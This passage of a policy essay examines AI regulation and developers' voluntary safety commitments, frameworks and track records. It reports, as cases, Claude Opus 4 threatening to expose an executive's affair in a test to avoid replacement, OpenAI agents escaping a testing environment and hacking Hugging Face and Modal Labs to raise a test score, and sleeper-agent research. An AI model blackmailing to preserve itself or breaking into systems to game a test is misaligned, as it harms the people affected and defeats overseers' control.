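Two parts of the EU system complicate the question of whether it is prior approval. The Commission's emergency power could keep a model off the market before anyone has used it. That is a veto of sorts, but the Commission has to take the initiative, and it needs both evidence that the developer has broken the law and an urgent risk. Some high-risk systems also need a check before sale. If OpenAI built a facial recognition system on its own model, and the Act required an outside assessment, the AI Office would have to arrange one before OpenAI could sell the system in the EU. This is prior approval or something very close to it, but it would cover a product for one particular use, and it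 won't apply until December 2027.

Developers might also delay releases until the AI Office seems satisfied, which would amount to informal approval. The office, which has 36 evaluators, could then become a bottleneck. There isn't much evidence of this yet.

Cruz's description of the EU system as a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process" was wrong about prior approval for frontier models. The system is a government regulatory process, and whether it is heavy-handed depends on disputed costs and benefits. Altman's complaint about features that were "not available in the EU" does not support this description, because the Act's duties on general-purpose models had not started to apply in May 2025. The delays he described must have had another cause, such as other European laws or the company's own caution.

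Schatz replied that he didn't think anyone was proposing European-style preapproval. This was a fair description of the hearing, but it accepted Cruz's mistake about Europe. It was also too sweeping for the wider debate, since Altman had proposed licensing. In September 2026, Schatz and Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills.

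### The case for real approval in the United States

By August 2026, at least one mainstream American think tank was openly asking for prior approval. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left group Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the government should review every frontier model before release and block any that fail.

Sexton argues that the United States already has a veto, but a badly designed one. On 12 June 2026, the government used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. According to Sexton, it acted after a call from another company that had found a way around the model's safeguards, and did not base the decision on any systematic evaluation. OpenAI had a model with similar capabilities but received no such order. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. Sexton concludes that a predictable legal process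 would be safer and fairer to developers.

The existing review is voluntary, so a developer can opt out. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, carries it out on a budget of $15 million. Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, whether CAISI decides on releases itself or the government licenses private auditors to check developers' safety claims. Blocks on a model would be temporary and reversible where possible, and defenders of critical infrastructure would get early access.

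Sexton denies wanting to give the government "a standing veto", but a rule that blocks a model's release if it fails a review would give it one. The memo's comparison with other products is also a little loose, because it lists cars with medicines and nuclear energy as things the government vets before they reach the public, although American carmakers certify their own vehicles.

The memo acknowledges several drawbacks. Developers release new models every few months, while the FDA can take years to act. Giving approval power to an executive agency could also make it easier for a president to block a model for political reasons, which is the problem the Fable 5 episode was supposed to illustrate. Private auditors might be quicker and more independent of the White House, but the developers would pay them, and they could approve models without real scrutiny.

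Finding qualified reviewers is another problem. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, a response to an earlier and weaker plan for government review, Hatheway (2026) objected that most people who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. Hatheway wants independent research institutes with their own computing power and stable funding. Without something like them, a reviewer would depend heavily on the developer's own tests, and official approval could make the public more confident than the evidence justifies.

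Approval at release would also come too late to prevent harm during testing, which can last for months. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, for example, escaped from a testing environment.

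## How developers describe their safety commitments to legislators

The United States has no formal approval process for AI models, so legislators learn how developers test them largely by asking the developers. After the May 2025 hearing, senators sent the executives written questions, and several asked for a promise. Many of the replies, which are included in the U.S. Senate transcript, sound like commitments.

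Legislators can rely on a commitment if it is specific, outsiders can check whether the company has kept it, breaking it would hurt the company, and the company cannot withdraw it at will. Suppose a developer promises to publish the results of its biological weapons tests for every new model on the day of release. This promise is specific, and anyone can check whether the results appeared, though not whether the tests were any good. Breaking the promise would hurt the developer's reputation if people noticed, but the developer could withdraw the promise at any time.

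A description of current practice, such as "we conduct extensive safety testing", can be true without committing a company to continue. A statement of values commits it to even less, because it is hard to say what would count as breaking it. For example, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that Anthropic was working to build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" AI. That is a good aim, but no senator could later show that Anthropic had abandoned it.

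### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, agreed to a list of eight commitments with the Biden administration. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they would:

- have their own staff and outsiders attack new models to find dangers, such as help with making weapons
- work toward sharing information about risks with governments and each other
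- protect the weights of unreleased models from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and video
- publish a report on the abilities, limits and safety tests of each significant new model
- prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

Eight more companies joined the voluntary commitments in September 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The promise to publish reports is fairly specific and easy to check, but the one about cancer and climate change hardly restrains the companies. Fortune (2023) noted that some of the pledges called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

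The pledges about particular models apply only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier". If "current" means July 2023, they cover nearly every important model released since. If the frontier moves as the technology improves, a company could leave out any model that didn't surpass the best existing one. The companies said they intended the pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

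In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the framework must set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. In the extreme, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

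This is much stronger than anything in the White House list, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publish their reasons. That flexibility is sensible up to a point, since making a company keep running a useless test helps nobody, but it also lets a company withdraw much of what it promised by explaining why.

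The Seoul signatories also affirmed best practices that cover all eight topics on the White House list, some of them almost word for word. A company that reaffirms the Seoul commitments therefore reaffirms most of its 2023 pledges without having to mention President Biden.

### The parts of a safety framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version in force when Altman answered the senators, is a typical example. It starts by setting "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds for each of the three areas OpenAI tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021. One way to reach Critical is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

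OpenAI then runs automated tests for these capabilities on every model the framework covers, and experts may follow up with a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study. The testers try to use a version that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker might find a way around the model's refusals.

A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring users, or limiting access. These must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

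OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends whether to release a model. Top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outsiders evaluate a model's capabilities only if OpenAI thinks the model needs deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

Finally, OpenAI may revise the framework and expects to do so before any of its models reaches Critical, so its firmest promise could change before it ever applies. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This is partly reasonable, because OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm if people can get the same help elsewhere, but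 it also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the others.

The research group METR compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve have provisions for updating the framework, but only nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. These counts don't measure how strict the provisions are.

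### Altman's written answers

Altman's answers on safety are mostly descriptions of what OpenAI already does:

| Question | Altman's answer | Type of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Does OpenAI maintain its 2023 commitments? (Schatz) | It "continues to prioritize" safe, secure and transparent AI | Values |
| Does it maintain its Seoul commitments? (Schatz) | It "remains committed" to fulfilling them, with a link to a progress report | Commitment |
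| Will it commit to regular public disclosures? (Schatz) | It has a long record of transparency | Past practice |
| Is thorough testing before release a core responsibility of the board? (Schatz) | OpenAI tests extensively, and a board committee oversees major releases | Current practice |
| Would voluntary cybersecurity standards help establish trust? (Rosen) | It tests models under its Preparedness Framework and works with outside experts | Current practice |
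| What is it doing about hallucinations, the false statements that models make up? (Markey) | It has usage policies | Current practice |

The answer about Seoul comes closest to the four properties. It refers to a specific public text, and outsiders can check parts of it in OpenAI's framework and its reports on new models. But Altman named no penalty for breaking the commitments, and OpenAI can revise its approach. Schatz asked whether OpenAI would keep the Seoul commitments after turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a public mission as well as its shareholders. Altman went back to saying that OpenAI would "continue to prioritize" safety.

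The progress report that Altman linked to, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), was also out of date. It described a rule that OpenAI could release only models with a risk score of "medium" or below after safeguards. OpenAI had dropped the "medium" level, and the rule with it, about six weeks before his answers were due. The report did include a warning that a revision was coming.

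Altman did not tell Schatz the most useful fact about the board. According to the progress report, the committee can delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns. The committee is not committed to using that power, but Schatz would at least have known who could stop a launch.

Altman told Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, that OpenAI works with experts on "rigorous third-party assessments" of its models. The American and British AI safety institutes had indeed both tested OpenAI's o1 model. But in his answer, Altman did not commit OpenAI to any outside testing of its next model before release.

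OpenAI's usage policies are rules for its customers, not commitments by OpenAI. Altman also told Markey that OpenAI enforces them through automated checks, human review and user reports. The policies may well reduce misuse, but they cannot stop a model from making things up. Altman might have misunderstood the question, since Markey asked what OpenAI was doing about "this issue" just after asking about misuse.

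### Evasion or caution

Altman's answer about the 2023 pledges looks evasive. Schatz had asked a yes-or-no question, and Altman's answer about Seoul shows that he could say "remains committed" when he wanted to. The White House had described its list as commitments to promote "the safe, secure, and transparent development and use of AI technology", and Altman repeated that phrase without mentioning the commitments.

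A more innocent explanation is that OpenAI might have wanted to avoid endorsing the previous administration's programme while still intending to do everything in it. Schatz called the 2023 pledges the "Biden Administration" commitments, and by May 2025 Donald Trump was president. Reaffirming the Seoul commitments would also be an odd way to escape the 2023 pledges, because the Seoul text covers the same topics and adds the promise not to release a dangerous model.

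Companies also tend to be careful in their written answers. Senator John Fetterman asked Brad Smith to repeat his commitment from the hearing that Microsoft's deal to buy nuclear power would not raise electricity rates for Pennsylvania households. Smith replied that Microsoft would pay the full cost of the plant's energy and capacity, which is not quite a promise that rates would not rise. But when Cantwell asked whether Microsoft would work with her on a privacy law, which would require little of the company, he said yes.

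Caution seems the more likely motive for Altman's answer, but he still did not say yes. The companies had intended the pledges to last until regulation replaced them, and no such American regulation had come into force. If a company stops affirming a promise because the president has changed, legislators can't count on that promise for longer than one presidential term.

### What Microsoft and Anthropic offered as proof

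Schatz didn't ask Smith about the 2023 or Seoul pledges, so there is no answer from him to compare with Altman's. Smith answered some other questions more directly than Altman did. He told Rosen that voluntary cybersecurity standards would be "a valuable step toward building trust".

Smith also gave Markey figures on hallucinations. Microsoft had improved Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI assistants, raising its pass rate on relevant questions from 88.6% to 95.7% and the accuracy of its citations from 85% to 90%. These figures are more informative than a reference to usage policies, but Microsoft did the measuring, they cover only one product, and Smith did not promise any level of accuracy in future.

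Smith came closer to a commitment on misuse. He said Microsoft's policy is to immediately cut off any state-backed hacker or criminal it sees using its AI, and to notify any other service providers they may be using. The policy is specific, but outsiders would struggle to check whether Microsoft follows it because they don't know which hackers and criminals it has seen.

In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark offered a House committee more evidence, some of it unflattering. He described a test in which the company's Claude Opus 4 model worked as an assistant at a fictional firm. The model read emails implying that an executive who was having an affair would soon replace it. In some runs, it threatened to reveal the affair. Clark stressed that this was an extreme experiment and that other companies' models behaved similarly.

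Clark deserves credit for telling Congress about risks from AI, but identifying them does not fix them. *Congress Asks Better Questions* reports that when he suggested safety testing might reduce such risks, Representative Neal Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better."

Clark also cited Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something triggers them to misbehave. He thought the difficulty of testing for such risks showed "a need for trust in AI model developers". That difficulty could equally be a reason to trust developers less, since it is hard to check whether they deserve trust.

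Clark's other main evidence was a voluntary agreement that lets NIST test Anthropic's models before and after release. This gives the government a real chance to check the company's work. But Clark noted that Anthropic "retains full autonomy" over releases, so a bad test result would not automatically stop a release.

In his written answers that September, *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), Clark asked Congress to authorise CAISI permanently and acknowledged that the government knows more about national security than Anthropic does. He also answered a question from Representative Haley Stevens, who had stated that Claude "consistently" refuses dangerous requests about biological weapons. Clark did not correct her, but he gave the results of Anthropic's test of several models on 24 such questions. The Chinese company DeepSeek's model refused 4, while two Claude models refused 13 and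 12. The Claude models were therefore considerably more careful than DeepSeek's but still answered about half the questions.

### Rewriting an answer as a commitment

Altman's answer to Rosen about outside assessments would need quite a lot of extra detail to have all four properties. It might read like this:

> Before OpenAI releases any new model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, it will give an evaluator of NIST's choice 30 days' access to the model, including a version that does not refuse requests. The evaluator may publish whatever it finds, except details that NIST considers dangerous. If OpenAI releases a model without giving this access, an independent trustee will pay $500 million of OpenAI's money to charity. OpenAI may end this agreement with 12 months' public notice, but must still honour it for any model it has begun to train.

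The figures are illustrative. The model size and the 30 days make the promise specific, and the evaluator can tell the public whether it got access. A contract with the trustee would let it pay out without asking OpenAI again. The notice period would allow for better tests but keep OpenAI from dropping the promise just before an awkward launch.

As with the EU's fines, deterrence depends on both the amount and the chance of having to pay it. The evaluator would know if OpenAI had denied it access, so OpenAI would face the full $500 million rather than a small chance of it.

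Even this version would not be prior approval, because OpenAI would only have to let someone evaluate the model before release and could still release it if the results were damning. But a single developer would have good reason to refuse these terms, since they could delay each of its launches by a month while its rivals faced no such delay.

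## Whether developers have kept their commitments

AI developers have kept some of the promises that nobody can enforce. They have a better record on promises to publish information than on promises to hold back a model.

### The White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) is the most detailed check of the 2023 White House pledges. The researchers scored 16 companies, the original 15 signatories plus Apple, which joined in July 2024. They scored each company on 30 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, using only what it had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

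The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%.

The pledge to protect model weights shows how the scoring worked. Wang and colleagues took three phrases from its text and turned each into a question. Does the company keep its weights in a secure environment? Does it have a programme to detect insiders who might steal them? Does it restrict access to staff who need it for their jobs? OpenAI had published evidence of secure storage and restricted access but not of an insider programme, so it scored 67%. The average for this pledge was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 23% instead, because its tables credit Palantir with full marks. Palantir is also on the list of companies with zero.)

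The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A zero for securing model weights means that the researchers found no public document showing that the company guards them. The company may still do so, and it has good reason not to publish details that could help thieves. Most of the pledges didn't commit companies to publishing how they were meeting them. A company could also earn a point by describing a practice it didn't follow, since the researchers couldn't check the companies' internal practices.

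Some points were also very easy to get. All 16 companies earned one for joining a forum on AI safety, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Fourteen got full marks for helping people recognise AI-generated audio and images, but eight of the 16 made no models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse material there.

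The study also does not compare the companies' behaviour with what they would have done without the pledges. All 16 companies described what their models can do, but such descriptions also advertise the models. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that fitted the pledges. To measure the effect of signing, they would have needed a record of each company's earlier practices, or a group of similar companies that never signed.

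The pledge to publish reports on new models is different, because a company that doesn't publish a report has broken it. Companies averaged 64% on this pledge, and only Anthropic scored 100%. Five of the 16 companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published safety evaluations of their flagship models. The missing evaluations are the study's best evidence of broken promises, although some of the other 11 companies could argue that their models were not powerful enough for the pledge to apply.

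### Late and missing reports

Even the companies with high scores have sometimes published safety documents late or not at all. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in what it called an experimental release. It published the model card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without such a document, saying it was not a frontier model.

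OpenAI had the better excuse because it already sold more capable models, but both companies relied on definitions that they controlled. People can misuse an "experimental" model as easily as any other, and a report that arrives three weeks late cannot help anyone decide whether to use the model during those weeks.

The Seoul signatories' promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is easier to check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers, five of which had published a framework by June 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not, but they had not signed in Seoul. Mistral and Z.ai (which signed under its older name, Zhipu) had signed and were 16 months late. Mistral may well have written a framework for the EU's code of practice, but in Seoul it had promised to publish one. Both companies clearly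 broke their commitment, and neither faced any penalty.

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the index, it gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F. The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and not every expert graded every area. These are the overall results, with the grades for three of the areas:

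| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | D |
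| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

(One line of the index gives OpenAI a C+, but its score is just below the 2.3 needed for that grade.)

These grades do not measure whether companies kept their word, because companies can gain credit for things few of them had promised to do, such as answering the Institute's own survey or endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the 35-question survey, but xAI did not, for the first time since the index began. The Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what the companies say about themselves.

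All three leading developers got their best grade for information sharing. They publish a lot, usually including what they promised, but they decide which models get a report and when to release it. The weaker companies publish much less. Mistral and Z.ai are among them, despite the promise both made in Seoul.

### Testing

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run documented tests for dangerous capabilities and give some outsiders access to their models. Two of the Institute's reviewers thought OpenAI's tests covered the widest range of risks. So Altman was telling the truth when he told Senator Hickenlooper that outside testers were part of OpenAI's process.

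The quality of the tests is harder to judge. According to the Future of Life Institute, almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay outside testers. Even an honest tester has a reason to soften criticism if they want more work. OpenAI also disclosed that some external testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use", too late to prevent any harm the model could have caused during that period.

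The reviewers also complained that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model they examined. Such a trial compares how well people perform a dangerous task, or a safe stand-in for one, with and without the model's help. Anthropic (2026) had partly answered this complaint several months before the index appeared. It had supported a large laboratory trial on biological risks, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The difficulty is real, but it also means that developers are releasing models faster than they can complete one of the most informative tests.

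Companies may be spending less time on the other tests too. The Decoder noted reports in April 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Even if these reports are correct, shorter reviews would not break OpenAI's White House pledge, which does not specify how long tests should last. The pledge does list the dangers that tests should cover, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence that their tests covered all of these dangers.

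Anthropic has since gone beyond its earlier promises. In the autumn of 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators had begun work. They could check whether a company's tests work as it describes, which readers of a published report cannot do.

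The leading developers have mostly kept their promises to test, but those promises were loose enough that a company could keep them with fairly weak tests.

### Revised safety frameworks

Developers can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the most important example, because other companies modelled theirs on it. Like OpenAI's framework, it tied safeguards to capability thresholds. The original version, quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

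This commitment always had an exception based on rivals' conduct, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how that exception widened. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. From the second version onwards, it was enough that another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also have pressed the US government to regulate. Many people nevertheless thought the promise to pause was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

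On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as its own commitment, but moved stronger protection against theft of its model weights by foreign states to the industry recommendations. Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them, whereas under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them only if rivals do so too or if it has a clear lead.

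Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change:

- Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so crossing one did little to persuade governments or rivals to act.
- The US government had moved slowly on safety and was more interested in competition and growth.
- Some of the strongest safeguards were beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND, for example, judged that protecting weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

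Williams and Freund say the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could force a very expensive pause. An Anthropic executive, quoted by Semafor, saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In return, Anthropic promised to publish a "roadmap" of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models. Outside experts must review the risk reports under certain conditions, which none of Anthropic's models met when the policy came out. The goals are not binding, but the company will publicly grade its own progress, and it reported meeting two in April 2026. It also promised to try to match any rival's safeguards that worked better at a similar cost.

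Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to think it was better than the alternatives. In their view, if Anthropic had kept its promise, it would have had to either pause and fall behind or use the exception for rivals, which would have given it a reason to play down the risk. They preferred that it be honest about what it would do. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers was much harsher, and thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

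A promise to pause matters only when a model gets close to a threshold, and Anthropic withdrew its promise after some of its models had, in its words, "clearly approached" the thresholds. A legislator who relied on the promise in 2023 would have lost it just when it was needed, though it is fair to prefer an open withdrawal to a quiet breach. Anthropic has also kept revising the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, was the fifth version in less than five months.

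The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. OpenAI added its clause about rivals ("we may adjust our requirements") in April 2025 and presented it as a response to shifts in the industry. In the same revision, it stopped requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation, according to Fortune (2025).

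The revisions have strengthened the frameworks in other ways. OpenAI added reports on how well its safeguards work, and Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation and models used only inside the company. Overall, developers have tended to promise more analysis but commit less often to stopping. New laws probably prompted some of the added analysis, since OpenAI wrote a separate governance framework in 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and European requirements.

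### Restraint that costs money

Developers have sometimes held back even when it hurt their business. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. The delay came before the White House pledges, so no such public promise can explain it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic later lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, out of concern about autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had abandoned an earlier ban on military uses.

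Complying with the old scaling policy also placed a burden on Anthropic. The company built filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and it turned on stricter safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic credits the policy with making its staff treat these safeguards as a condition of release. This is some evidence that a voluntary framework can change what a company does, although it comes from Anthropic itself, which considered the burden reasonable.

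The most recent example is from 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that no safety or security incident had prompted it.

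Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Even if 100 people stayed on those projects for only six weeks, they would do more than 11 person-years of work.

The 42-day delay will probably do little to slow AI down. Lifland (2026) estimated its effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. He found that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length, although he thought this estimate was slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

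But this estimate doesn't rule out that the delay hurt Anthropic's business or that it was useful. A company can lose customers to a rival in six weeks even if the field barely slows. And if Anthropic uses the time to stop someone stealing its weights, the benefit won't appear in a forecast of when dangerous capabilities arrive.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway. The embedded evaluators might be able to answer that, if Anthropic lets them publish what they find.

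In the same essay, Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making AI more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more than the training delay. If Anthropic keeps waiting 14 days while AI takes over AI research, he estimates that this would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, so the company can presumably end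 it at any time.

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training when its safety measures fell behind, but in November it delayed training because it wanted better safety measures. It deserves some credit for this restraint, but it chose when to delay and for how long, and no published rule required it to. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar complaint about earlier changes of pace at Anthropic, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

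## Whether voluntary standards can be enough: the argument premise by premise

Developers' mixed record does not settle whether voluntary standards are enough, since a law might do worse. The argument that they are enough has four premises:

- Developers know the technology better than any regulator does.
- They can change their own rules faster than a legislature can change a law.
- Customers, reputation and the threat of lawsuits reward them for being safe.
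- A standard that a government fixes early locks in mistakes.

If all four are true, government standards would add little to what developers already do, and might do some damage.

Hardly anyone defends the whole argument. Altman warned the Senate about early standards, but when Schatz asked him whether self-regulation was enough, he said no. Amodei has at various times defended the premises about speed, reputation and early mistakes, but he now wants legislation.

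President Trump has probably come closest to making the full argument that voluntary standards can be enough. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed his White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page safety pact. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the pact "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed the pact but called it only "a start". Its text leaves room for future laws.

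### Knowledge, speed and early mistakes

Cruz told the 2025 hearing that AI engineers know how to build responsibly without officials telling them how. According to IAPP, Altman suggested that the industry could find the right standards and guardrails on its own. Much of this is true, because developers train the models, see the raw test results, and employ most of the people who can evaluate them.

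But developers who know how to build a model may not know what harm it could do. Much of the relevant knowledge about pathogens, power grids and foreign spies is outside the companies, and Jack Clark of Anthropic told Congress that the government knows more than his company about national security. Developers can also be wrong about their own models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, though OpenAI did not intend them to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, and that they carried out both attacks to get a better score on a cybersecurity test.

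A defender of self-regulation can fairly reply that an outside regulator would probably have known even less about those agents. That is a good reason to let developers write the detailed rules, but it doesn't show that they will act on what they know. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is correct, people inside OpenAI knew enough to be worried, but their warnings didn't prevent the hacking.

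Amodei defends the premise about speed in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI went from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the big developers. A company can replace an outdated test in days, while a legislature might take years.

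Under voluntary standards, a company can drop a good rule as quickly as a bad one. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training just as its models approached the thresholds at which the promise would have mattered. A law can require testing and let developers choose the tests, much as American meat safety rules do with processors' plans. This answers the objection that companies need the freedom to drop rules so that they don't have to keep running tests that no longer measure anything. Amodei does not think slow legislation is a reason to do without it. In June 2026 he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

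Altman worried that a bad early standard could set the industry back. Amodei raised a similar worry in a January 2026 essay. In a passage that Lockwood quotes, he saw a "genuine risk" that overly prescriptive laws would impose tests that waste time without improving safety, which he called "safety theater". A law written in 2023, for example, might have required developers to check what a chatbot says, and so failed to cover the danger of agents that break into other companies' computers.

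However, waiting can also lock in mistakes. Companies sign contracts, raise money and design products around current practices, so a later rule costs more to adopt. According to Axios, about 40% of the American stock market depended on optimism about AI by July 2026. A government that waits for the perfect standard may find that imposing it would do too much economic damage. Mistakes caused by waiting can also be harder to undo, since a developer can stop paying for a useless test but can't recover stolen model weights.

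A supporter of waiting could fairly answer that bad statutes often survive for decades because nobody gets round to repealing them. An expiry date would help, because the rule would lapse unless the legislature renewed it.

These three premises are mostly true, but they support a flexible law that sets broad duties, lets developers work out the methods, and requires frequent review of the result. They support having no law only if developers already have a strong enough reason to be safe, so the argument depends mostly on the premise about incentives.

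### Customers, reputation and recruits

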